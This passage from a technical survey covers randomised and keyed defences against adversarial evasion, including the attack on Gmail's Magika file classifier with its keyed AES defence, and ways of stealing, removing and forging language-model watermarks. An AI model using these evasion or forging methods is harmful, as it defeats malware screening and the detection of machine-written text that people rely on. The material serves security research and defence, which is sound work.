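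A defence is easier to test when its choices are fixed. Lucas and colleagues propose searching a grid of small changes to an image and checking whether an ordinary attack misses errors that the search finds. On one defence without randomness, a single run of projected gradient descent found errors for 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid search found them for 95%. If the defence made new random choices for each decision, a tester could not tell from one answer whether a point on the grid reliably fools the system.

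### Picking one network at random

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of networks from different random starting weights. The attacker could inspect one network from the pool and used it to make adversarial examples. The system classified each example either with one network picked at random or by a majority vote of the whole pool. The table gives accuracy for pools of ten, with the size of the adversarial change on a scale of 0 to 1.

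| Dataset and largest change | Network the attacker had | Random pick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 43.5% | 71.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 15.8% | 58.1% | 66.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 55.8% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, 0.06 | 46.5% | 64.7% | 74.9% |

The vote did better than the random pick every time, even though it uses no new randomness. One reason is that the random pick sometimes landed on the network the attacker had used. Most of the protection came from the differences between the networks, and picking one at random lost some of it.

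The attack was fairly weak. It took only ten steps towards a chosen wrong class, and in the mildest of these CIFAR-10 tests even the network it directly targeted kept 43.5% accuracy. The attacker also did not try to fool several networks at once.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) considers an attacker who can inspect every network. It examines a design in which one network gets ordinary adversarial training and a second is trained on examples that fool the first. The system picks one of the two at random for each image, choosing the first about 90% of the time. The design was originally tested with an attack that tried to raise the two networks' average error, weighted by how often the system used each one. With only two networks, this average could be computed exactly, so sampling error could not have weakened the attack.

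The attack was weak because it optimised the wrong objective. Suppose a system picks one of two detectors with equal probability. Evading either detector takes a change of size 3 in the direction that works best against it, and the two directions are perpendicular. The attacker can make a change of size up to 3.5. An attack on the average of the two detectors moves midway between the two directions, so it moves only 3.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.5 in each, which is too little to evade either detector. A change aimed at one detector evades it, so it succeeds half the time.

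If two detectors' gradients point in opposite directions, an attack that follows their average may not move at all. Training detectors to have different gradients can therefore make a randomised ensemble look robust only because it disrupts the attack used to test it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the networks one at a time. For each, it looks for an adjustment to the change made so far that would fool that network, and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the attack always finds a change that fools at least one member, if a small enough change exists, for ensembles of linear two-class detectors that all classify the input correctly.

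The table compares the results with those of a single adversarially trained network. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 4 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Single network | Ensemble, average attacked | Ensemble, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
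| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ensembles appeared to be 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a single network, but were 3 to 5 points less accurate under the stronger attack. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the stronger attack was close to what we would expect if the second network contributed nothing, because using the first network 90% of the time, at its usual accuracy of 45.7%, gives 0.9 × 45.7% ≈ 41%. The best choice under that attack was to use the first network every time.

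Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the original attack from ten random points for each image, but this didn't reveal the problem. The ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, which makes ensemble members rely on different brittle features. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples made to fool another, so transfer was low. When the system picked among them at random, its accuracy was 43.4% under the attack on the average and 14.9% under the stronger attack.

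### When to randomise

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) used game theory to work out how often a defender should use each of two detectors. In their model, the attacker observes the system's past decisions and then chooses a detector to attack. The defender's best choice depends on whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate.

In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that evades one particular detector. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two detectors disagree, and let p be the probability that the system uses detector A. Vorobeychik and Li assume that an input made to evade one detector also evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker's chance of success is then

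1 − (1 − p) × Δ when attacking A,

1 − p × Δ when attacking B.

Using A more often helps an attacker who targets A and hinders one who targets B. The attacker chooses the easier target, so the defender does best by making both equally easy, with p = 1/2. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − Δ/2. This holds even if one detector makes more ordinary mistakes than the other.

The benefit of randomising can be tiny. Two detectors disagree only when at least one is wrong, so if each has a 1% error rate, they disagree on at most 2% of inputs. Randomising between them would then reduce the attacker's success rate only from 100% to 99%. Vorobeychik and Li note the odd implication that more accurate detectors give worse protection against targeted attacks, but they don't recommend using bad detectors.

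That estimate is probably too pessimistic for detectors whose transfer rate is well below their rate of agreement on ordinary inputs. If the transfer rate is 50% in both directions, choosing one of two detectors at random would let through 75% of inputs made to evade one of them. Flagging an input whenever either detector does would let through 50%, and resubmitting the same inputs would not raise that figure.

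Unequal transfer rates also change how often the defender should use each detector. Suppose 20% of inputs that evade A also evade B, but 80% of those that evade B also evade A. The defender should then use A 80% of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 84%, compared with 90% under an equal split.

Indiscriminate attacks affect a broad range of inputs and don't depend much on which detector the defender uses. Randomising between detectors therefore has little effect on them, so the defender should usually use the more accurate detector every time. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack, while fraudulent messages written for a particular person are closer to targeted attacks.

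They also tested how well an attacker could imitate a randomised spam filter. They split the features of Enron emails into two separate sets and trained a filter on each. The system picked one of the two filters at random for each message, and the attacker trained a substitute model on the system's answers. Randomising made the substitute less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender used more training data, because both filters became better at recognising spam and therefore more alike. The experiment did not measure how often the attacker could evade the system.

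### Random scores

Random variation in a detector's scores also hinders query attacks, because the attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested attackers who average up to ten answers for each version of an image. Those who averaged all ten were limited to 10,000 queries. The attackers succeeded on about 70% to 80% of CIFAR-10 images against three earlier randomised defences. The paper's new defence multiplies the network's raw scores by a random factor before reporting probabilities. In the paper's tests, this reduced the attackers' success rate by at least about 45%.

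Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, so the defence gives an image the same label each time. An attacker therefore cannot get a different decision by resubmitting the image, but the defence does nothing to stop attacks that use only the label.

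## Gmail's file-type classifier

In 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind showed that they could get malware through Gmail by changing a few bytes of a file. They tested several defences based on random seeds and secret keys against attackers who could train hundreds or thousands of substitute models. Gmail adopted the defence they recommended, which scrambles part of each file with a secret key before classifying it.

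### How Magika routes files

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much computation, so Gmail first checks each file for signs of known malware. If it finds none, it uses file-type classifiers to identify the kind of file, such as a PDF or a Windows program, and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that kind.

Gmail's file-type classifier is Magika, a small neural network that Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Magika*. They trained it on 24 million files to recognise 113 file types, and it was right about 99% of the time on test files. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, and the researchers estimated that Magika sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would otherwise not have examined them.

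Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end and ignoring any blank space at either end of the file. Its network then gives each file type a probability. Magika returns the most likely type that clears the threshold for that type, or a generic label such as "unknown" if none does. Reading so little keeps the time per file nearly constant, at about 6 milliseconds, but it also means that Magika ignores 99.97% of a 5-megabyte file.

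Magika identifies file types, not malware, so evading it means getting it to return the wrong type. A malicious PDF with the wrong label goes to the wrong scanner, which spares the attacker the harder task of fooling the PDF scanner. The success rates below count wrong labels, not delivered malware, and some wrong labels wouldn't help an attacker. For example, Gmail uses Magika to enforce its ban on executable attachments, so it might block a PDF labelled as a Windows program.

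### A public copy of the production model

Google released Magika's code and trained parameters in February 2024. According to *Magika* (2024), the aim was to help other developers identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to files that would mislead it, although they thought automating this without breaking the files might be hard.

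Nasr and colleagues sent test files through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, and concluded that its classifier used the same parameters as the public version. An attacker could therefore practise on an exact copy of the production model without sending Google anything. Researchers had to reverse-engineer Cylance's antivirus product to get similar access to its model.

Nasr and colleagues first attacked the public model directly, using 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to make the model misclassify 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes. Five bytes are 0.3% of what Magika reads, though only a millionth of a 5-megabyte file. Relative to the model's input, the changes were about as large as those in attacks on other classifiers.

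This first test did not require the altered files to still open. The researchers then tried seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and changed only bytes that didn't affect how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough to evade Magika 90% of the time in every format, and with more changes every file evaded it. Needing to change 13 bytes is unlikely to constrain an attacker, since most common binary formats allow changes to over 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes.

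To test the whole system, the researchers emailed an altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. Besides fooling Magika, they had to evade older file-type tools and choose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed. They also had to send the file without its .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Some computers would not open the file unless the recipient restored the extension. The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work, because it used only one file.

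### New seeds and architectures

The simplest defence was to leave the released model public and train a private one for Gmail with a different seed. Nasr and colleagues tested this by collecting about 20 million files from sources similar to Google's and training substitute models with different starting weights and data order.

An attacker with one substitute model fooled the private model 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, whereas direct attacks on the public model had succeeded 90% of the time with only five. But an attacker with more substitutes could look for changes that fooled all of them at once. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became almost as effective as a direct attack on the private model.

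A short calculation shows why more substitutes help. Suppose that changing a byte shifts a model's score by c + s points, where c is the same for every seed and s varies independently from seed to seed. Across all the possible changes, c and s follow bell-shaped distributions around zero, with variances σ_c² and σ_s². If the attacker picks a change that shifts the average score of N substitutes by a points, the expected shift on a new model is

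a × σ_c² ÷ (σ_c² + σ_s² ÷ N).

The table assumes that σ_s² is four times σ_c².

| Substitutes | Share of the shift that carries over to a new model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 512 | 99% |

Averaging leaves mainly the weaknesses that all the models share, as when buyers pool their copies, but it can't create such weaknesses. If c were close to zero for every possible change, the attacker would find only changes with tiny effects and would need a great many of them.

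Training substitutes takes time, but not a prohibitive amount. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on one high-end consumer graphics card. A hundred substitutes would take nearly two years on one such card, or a week on a hundred of them. Magika was very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data, so an attacker could probably stop much earlier.

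Giving the private model a different architecture made transfer from a single substitute even harder. The attacker responded by varying the substitutes' architectures too, using one to four convolutional layers, filter sizes from 8 to 16, and one to four further layers. Attacks succeeded more often as the number and variety of substitutes increased, but Nasr and colleagues say that even many varied substitutes can't guarantee evasion if the defender has a lot of computing power.

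The choice of architecture would be a weak key. If all the filters in a model are the same size, those ranges allow only 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 combinations, not counting differences in layer width. The attacker also doesn't need to find the right combination, because models with different architectures learn many of the same signs of a file's type.

### Secret reading positions

The private model can also read different parts of the file. In this defence, it still reads 1,536 bytes in three segments, but the start and length of each segment are secret. The defender can move the segments by up to a few hundred bytes in either direction. If an attacker changes a byte at the very start of the file, for example, the private model may never read it.

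This worked well against an attacker with one substitute model. Nasr and colleagues then trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions and lengths, and the attack's success rate rose above 90%.

The attacker needed only a tiny sample of the possible keys. Even with fixed lengths, if each of the three starting points could take 600 values, there would be 216 million combinations, and 4,096 substitutes would cover fewer than one in 50,000 of them. But similar keys select many of the same bytes. If a 512-byte segment moves by 100 bytes, the old and new segments share 412 bytes, so a change to one of those can work under both keys.

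The researchers also considered an attacker who could send test files to the private model and use its answers to narrow down the secret positions. This is a form of key recovery, as in the attacks on Anagram and KIDS. The attacker could then train substitutes with roughly the right positions, which reduced the computing needed.

Keeping the positions secret, changing the seed and changing the architecture each did little harm to accuracy on ordinary files, so a defender could adopt any of them. However, they mainly hinder attackers who can't train many models.

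### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues also trained private models on altered files with their correct labels. They altered up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes per file, choosing changes that misled the public model.

The resulting models resisted changes up to the size used in training, but larger changes succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Training on larger changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% with 10-byte changes and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

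Gmail handles at least 100 billion files a week. If those files resembled the test set, a drop of two percentage points in accuracy would mean at least 2 billion more misclassified files a week. They probably don't, since the test set has roughly equal numbers of each type, but even a much smaller increase would matter. Attackers could also train their substitutes in the same way. For these reasons, the researchers did not pursue this defence further.

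### Making the public model misleading

The next defence changed the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had proposed this method, called similarity unpairing, in 2023. The defender trains a copy of the private model a little further, so that it stays accurate but responds differently to small changes in the input, and then publishes the copy.

The further training minimises

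classification error + λ × cos(g_public, g_private),

where g_public and g_private are the two models' gradients for the same file, and λ sets how much weight to give their difference. As in ensembles trained to have different gradients, the aim is that a small change made for one model does little against the other.

Ten passes of this training barely affected the public model's accuracy and reduced transfer from the public model to the private one. Nasr and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew about the method and used it to make additional altered copies of the public model. With enough copies, the attacker needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90% success.

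Unpairing has a more basic limit, because it leaves the private model unchanged and can't protect it from attacks that don't use the public model. An attacker can train an ordinary substitute from scratch, using files from similar sources. The public model's misleading gradients then make no difference, and the attacker is in much the same position as in the test of different seeds, where one substitute gave 35% success at ten bytes.

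### One round of AES

The defence Gmail adopted scrambles the model's input with part of a cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks by repeating a set of operations, called a round, ten times with a 128-bit key and more times with longer keys. A standard round replaces each byte using a fixed lookup table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key.

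Gmail divides the private model's 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks, applies one round of scrambling to each block with a secret key, and gives the result to a network trained on files scrambled with the same key. *Sitatapatra* also used keys to make networks differ, but put the keys inside the network.

In standard AES, after one round that includes the mixing step, each group of four output bytes depends on only four of the block's 16 input bytes. For the first group, these are bytes 1, 6, 11 and 16:

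output = M · [S(x₁ ⊕ k₁), S(x₆ ⊕ k₆), S(x₁₁ ⊕ k₁₁), S(x₁₆ ⊕ k₁₆)] ⊕ k′.

Here x₁ is the first input byte, k₁ is the first byte of the key, and k′ is four more bytes that AES derives from the key. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, S is the lookup table, and M is the mixing step.

The lookup table scatters similar values widely, so changing an input byte from 65 to 66 has apparently unrelated effects under different keys. This would greatly reduce c, the part of the effect that all the models share, in the earlier calculation. Varying the reading positions had a weaker effect because it mostly moved bytes around without changing their values.

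### Why more rounds make the model worse

A second round would make each output byte depend on all 16 bytes of its block. This helps encryption by removing small regularities in the input, but a classifier needs some of those regularities.

Suppose that each byte in a certain block has its most typical value in 90% of PDF files, independently of the others. After one round, a group of four output bytes depends on four input bytes, so it takes its typical value in at least

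0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of PDFs. After two or more rounds, it depends on all 16, and we can expect the typical value in only about

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%.

The network then has much less to learn from. Nasr and colleagues found that a single round had only a modest effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly as they added more rounds.

They also had to encrypt each block separately, a mode called electronic codebook (ECB). Cryptographers usually avoid ECB because identical blocks give identical outputs, which reveals patterns in the data, but a classifier relies on those patterns. In another common mode, cipher block chaining, each block's output also depends on the blocks before it, so one unusual byte near the start of a file changes all the output that follows. Nasr and colleagues found that chaining made the model much less accurate.

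The need for accuracy therefore limits how much the key can hide. If a pattern is still recognisable after scrambling under every key, networks trained with different keys can all learn it and may share a weakness.

The researchers suspect the method works for Magika because file types differ so much that enough differences remain after the scrambling for the network to tell them apart. They don't know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns. Malware detection could be one of these, since a malicious PDF and a harmless one may differ in only a few places.

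### The test against 512 other keys

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the method but not the key. The attacker trained 512 substitute classifiers with different keys and seeds, each on a different sample of similar files, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. According to the researchers' summary, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

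An attack using 512 substitute models, each trained with its own key, is a much stronger test than most keyed image classifiers faced. MaungMaung and colleagues, for example, used at most five keys. Each substitute shows the attacker how a working model with that key would behave, so 512 of them give a fair picture of what such models have in common.

It is still somewhat uncertain how much the key contributes, because the two defences faced different numbers of substitutes. The secret reading positions failed against an attacker with as many as 4,096, whereas the AES test used 512. An attacker with 4,096 keyed substitutes might also do better than 20%, although the gain would be small if 512 were enough to find most of the shared weaknesses.

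The search method could also have limited the attacker. The attack uses gradients to choose which bytes to change, but gradients are a poor guide to the effect of changing a byte when a lookup table scatters similar values. Nasr and colleagues don't explain how the attack dealt with this. If it had trouble fooling even the substitutes, the low success rate would partly reflect a weak search. They also describe an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, without using gradients, but they don't report a result for that attacker against the keyed model.

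Fifty bytes is 3.3% of the model's input, and an attacker could change far more in many files. Nasr and colleagues saw more misclassifications when the attacker changed more bytes, but thought some of these might be ordinary errors rather than transfer. The distinction doesn't matter to the attacker, because the file goes to the wrong scanner in either case.

The researchers claim only that publishing an ordinary version of Magika gives attackers no advantage against a private version with a key. They accept that attacks made on unrelated models might still transfer to the private version.

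### How one round differs from full AES

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and no known attack on full AES comes close to recovering the key in a practical amount of time. That strength depends on repeating the rounds, because a single round leaves most bytes of the block and parts of the key separate. The ten rounds of AES-128 combine every byte of the block with every part of the key many times.

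Someone able to compare a few blocks before and after a single round could work out the key one byte at a time. Each of the 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so this takes about 16 × 256 = 4,096 trials instead of up to 2^128. KIDS had a similar weakness.

Gmail's attackers can't use this shortcut directly because the scrambled blocks stay on Google's servers, where attackers can't see them. Keeping the blocks hidden makes the defence safer than one round of AES would be for encrypting messages.

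Even full AES would not guarantee that evasion fails to transfer, because an attacker who has a change that works under most keys does not need the secret key. The evidence that such changes are rare comes from the test with 512 substitutes, not from the security record of AES.

### Attacks that don't depend on transfer

An attacker who obtains the private model and its key can attack it directly. Nasr and colleagues say that direct attacks work better than transferred ones, but give no success rate for the keyed model. Gmail is less exposed to this than a company that sells antivirus software, because Gmail's users never receive a copy of the model that they could take apart. But one theft would expose every user whose attachments go through the same model.

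Google could then replace the key by training a new model. Training the original Magika took a week on one graphics card, so a company as large as Google could do this quickly, and it wouldn't have to send customers an update.

An attacker can also learn from Gmail's responses by emailing files to their own account and checking whether they arrive, as the researchers did. Gmail has other filters, so the attacker can't tell which filter blocked a file. Sending thousands of suspicious attachments might also draw attention. Even so, Nasr and colleagues accept that enough queries could defeat the keyed model. They didn't measure how many it would take, so it is unclear how much the key helps against such an attacker.

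Nasr and colleagues also made the keyed model misclassify files by changing a large number of bytes at random, which requires no substitute model, queries or knowledge of the key. The key can hide which bytes matter most, but an attacker who changes enough bytes will damage the important ones anyway.

Gmail could reduce this risk by sending files of uncertain type to several scanners. Magika already gives a file a generic label when no type clears its threshold. Google said in 2024 that about 3% of files remained unidentified. At 100 billion files a week, that is about 3 billion, so the extra scanning would take a lot of computation, but the other 97% of files would not need it.

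Some files are valid in more than one format, so one program may open them as scripts and another as documents. Fratantonio and colleagues note that Magika assigns only one type to each of these files, and a secret key doesn't change that. Sending a file to the scanners for its two or three most likely types would help, and would also make a single wrong label less harmful.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware defences, not to stop every attack. By that standard, the keyed model is attractive because its one round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file, or under 0.02% of Magika's usual processing time.

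### Magika since the study

Gmail was already using the keyed model when the study came out, so the original attack should no longer work there. The researchers said they would release the code for the defence alongside Magika's public code, but they kept the attack code private and offered it to universities on request.

In November 2025, Google released a new public version of Magika, which recognises more than 200 file types and has a faster engine. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) covered accuracy, speed and file types but didn't mention the attack or a keyed version. Neither did the front page of Google's *Magika* code repository in July 2026.

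The newest public model also reads files differently. It takes 1,024 bytes from each end of a file and none from the middle, according to the documentation for *Magika*, a version of the tool for the Elixir programming language. The results of 5 and 13 bytes therefore apply to an older model, but reading 2,048 bytes instead of 1,536 is no particular reason to expect the new model to be much harder to fool.

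Later research on Magika has addressed other questions. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), for example, compares it with a new classifier for text files. All the evidence that the key works still appears to come from the team that designed the defence. Other researchers can't inspect Gmail's private model, and Google hasn't shared its training data, so anyone repeating the test would first have to collect millions of files and train hundreds of keyed models.

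## Secret keys in detectors for language models

Gmail's key changes how a detector reads files that other people made. The owner of a language model can also use a key to change what the model writes, then run a detector that looks for the change. This hidden change is called a watermark. Watermarks also exist for pictures and sound.

An attacker may want to remove a watermark or forge one. Removing it is evasion, because machine-written text then passes as human writing. Forging puts the mark on content that the owner's model did not produce, for example to make a company's model appear to have written a threat. A forgery is in effect a deliberate false alarm. Extra keys can make forging harder but removal easier.

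### Probing an image watermark

Engineers have long watermarked pictures to trace illegal copies. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes a simple scheme that adds a secret pattern of noise, too faint to see, to the pixels. The detector computes the weighted sum w · x, where w is the pattern and x is the picture, and reports a watermark if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Some devices and websites let anyone check whether a picture carries a mark. An attacker can submit a marked picture, alter it slightly and resubmit it until the detector no longer reports the mark. By finding many points where the answer changes, the attacker can also work out the mark's pattern, much as Pastrana Portillo recovered Anagram's mask. If the detector uses a weighted sum, the number of points needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. An attacker who has the pattern can remove the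 mark cleanly or add it to any other picture.

One answer was to divide the pixels at random among several sub-detectors and combine their results, much as Anagram's mask divides a packet. The combination rule matters here. If each of m sub-detectors computes a weighted sum over its own pixels and the system averages the sums, the result is

(w₁ · x₁ + … + wₘ · xₘ) ÷ m = (w · x) ÷ m,

which is the original detector with a different scale. A majority vote does change the decision boundary, because altering a pixel matters only if it tips the sub-detector that reads it.

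Watermark designers also tried giving random answers near the boundary and watching for users who sent many queries close to it. According to Quiring and colleagues, randomisation defeats simple attacks but can't rule out that others will succeed. They found that machine-learning researchers had developed many of the same attacks and defences without noticing the earlier work on watermarks. But in 2017 they knew of no machine-learning defence that looked for suspicious sequences of queries, as Blacklight later did.

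### Favoured words

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a watermark into this step:

1. A formula combines the previous token with the secret key to produce a seed.
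2. The seed determines a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The system adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, and the model then picks its next token as usual.

The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If a quarter of the tokens are green, δ = 2, and every token fits equally well, the chance of a green one rises from 25% to about 71%. If only one token fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus makes almost no difference. This keeps the text readable, but predictable passages carry little of the mark.

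The detector needs the key but not the language model. It works out the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's T tokens are green. If the count is G, the score is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator of z is the standard deviation of that number. In an example from the paper, 28 of a text's 36 tokens are green, with γ = 0.25. The expected number by chance is 9, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so z = (28 − 9) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 7.3, which is above the usual threshold of 4.

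At that threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked 200-token texts, using δ = 2 and green lists that held half the vocabulary. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

### False alarms with ten keys

If z follows a bell curve, it exceeds 4 for about 0.003% of unmarked texts. An owner who checks each text against ten keys and counts a match with any of them raises the false-alarm probability at most tenfold, to about 0.03%, as in any ensemble that flags an input when one member does. Raising the threshold to about 4.5 brings the probability back to 0.003%, so false alarms are not a serious obstacle to using several keys.

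The bell curve is only an approximation, however. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score gives more false alarms in practice than the nominal rate. For a text of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25, a score above 4 requires at least 20 green tokens. The exact probability of that is about 0.009%, three times the nominal figure. Repetition makes false alarms more common still, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

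### Learning the mark from marked text

An attacker who collects enough marked text can learn which tokens the key favours without using the detector. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on marked text learned to produce the mark. Marks that distorted the original model's choices less were harder to learn. *DITTO* (2025) used a similar method to forge SynthID, Google DeepMind's text watermark, which works differently from a green list.

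In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker learned the watermark from the model's answers to 10,000 queries, and could forge it about equally well whichever key the owner had chosen. A longer key would not have helped, because the attacker learned the key's effects without guessing its value. An ordinary paraphrasing program usually left the watermark in place, but removed it consistently when it could use what the attacker had learned.

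Some forgeries require no learning. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took genuine marked text and had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in a sentence to make it false. About 94% of the altered texts still scored above 4. They read 100 of the altered texts and found 92 both fluent and inaccurate. No choice of key prevents this attack, and it is easier when the mark is harder to remove, because the attacker can change more words before the mark disappears.

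### How many words the key reads

The green list can depend on more than one earlier token, and *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) explains the trade-off in choosing how many. If the list depends on few tokens, the same lists recur often and an attacker can learn them. If it depends on many, editing any one of them changes the list, so paraphrasing erases the mark.

In a simplified example, a marked text has 200 tokens, of which 75% are green instead of the expected 25%, so z ≈ 16.3. An attacker then rewrites a random fifth of the tokens. If the green list at each position depends on the h tokens before it, a token still counts as intended only if it and those h tokens are all unchanged, which happens with probability 0.8^(h+1). The remaining tokens are green only by chance.

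| Earlier tokens that set the list | Possible lists, with 50,000 tokens | Tokens that still count | z after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 13.1 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 64% | 10.5 |
| 3 | about 10^14 | 41% | 6.7 |
| 7 | about 10^33 | 17% | 2.7 |

If the lists depend on the seven earlier tokens, an attacker would have great difficulty learning them but could remove the watermark by rewriting a fifth of the text. Using a single list that doesn't depend on earlier tokens makes the watermark much harder to remove, but the attacker then has only that list to learn.

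Newer designs are meant to ease this trade-off. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) presents a mark that reads many tokens and that resisted both removal and forging better than earlier marks in the paper's own tests. *TANGO* (2026) marks pairs of tokens in text from diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In that paper's own tests, an attacker who had the model but not the key could forge the mark in 4% of cases, compared with 51% for a green-list mark.

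### Removing a mark by averaging over keys

An owner can make the mark harder to learn by using several keys, so that the text an attacker collects contains a mixture of marks. But if the owner switches keys between queries, the attacker can see how the model would continue the same text under different keys. Most keys don't boost a token that one particular key makes more likely, so averaging the next-token probabilities across keys weakens every key's mark at once.

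With n keys, the average bonus for any one key's green tokens falls from δ to δ/n. The table assumes δ = 2, green lists that each contain half the vocabulary, and 200 tokens that could all be chosen freely.

| Keys averaged | Tokens that are green under a given key | z for that key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 66% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.8 |

At a threshold of 4, averaging over five keys would remove the mark. Real text is more predictable than this, so the mark starts out weaker and fewer keys may be enough.

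Qi Pang and colleagues show, mathematically and in experiments, that using more keys can help against attackers who try to learn the watermark, but also makes the watermark easier to remove.

They also looked at detectors that anyone can query, which help attackers with both kinds of attack. Adding random noise to the detector's score hinders forging, but if the noise changed with each query, an attacker could cancel it by submitting the same text repeatedly. They therefore compute the noise from the text, so the same text always gets the same score.

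### One random key for each answer

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule for combining results from several keys. The owner has r keys and picks one at random for each answer. The detector checks a text against all of them and accepts it as genuine only if exactly one matches. If none matches, the owner's model didn't write the text, and if two or more match, someone has probably forged it.

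An attacker who learns from a mixture of answers tends to pick up traces of every key, and a forgery with all those traces fails the test. The table shows how often forging succeeded when the owner's model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama. A forgery counted as a success only if the text was also harmful. The last column gives a theoretical limit for the exactly-one rule.

| Keys | Accept if any key matches | Accept if exactly one matches | Limit |
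|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% | 42% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% | 39% |

Using more keys helps even under the ordinary rule (second column), presumably because the attacker learns each mark less well. The exactly-one rule accounts for the rest of the improvement. In a separate test, the attacker trained a model to imitate the marked text. Using four keys cut the forging success rate from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another.

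The limit comes from a short calculation. Suppose a forgery matches each key with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it matches exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1),

which is highest when p = 1/r. With four keys, this gives 0.75³ ≈ 42%. The limit doesn't depend on how much marked text the attacker has, but it also never falls below about 37%, however many keys the owner uses. The much lower rates in the experiments show that those attackers didn't reach the best value of p. They couldn't use the detector, so they had no easy way to find it.

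Aremu and colleagues stress that the limit depends on the matches being independent and equally likely, and that hiding which key produced each answer doesn't guarantee either condition. An attacker who can sort the answers by key can also learn one key's mark separately.

In one test, an attacker received examples labelled with the correct one of four keys. The attacker used them to train a classifier that sorted new answers by key with up to 92% accuracy, then learned to forge from the largest group. The forgeries succeeded up to 65% of the time.

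Another attacker had no labels and grouped the answers by similarity. With 5,000 answers per key, this attacker had a success rate of 62% against a watermark with one fixed green list per key and 45% against one whose lists depend on earlier tokens. The rate against the second watermark fell to 1% or less when the attacker didn't know its settings. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that attackers know everything about a system except the key, so the owner should plan for the 45% rate.

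Averaging over keys helps an attacker evade a keyed image classifier, but it hinders a forger, because the resulting text matches several keys and the exactly-one rule rejects any text that matches more than one. The rule would not help a malware detector, where the attacker wants to pass under every key.

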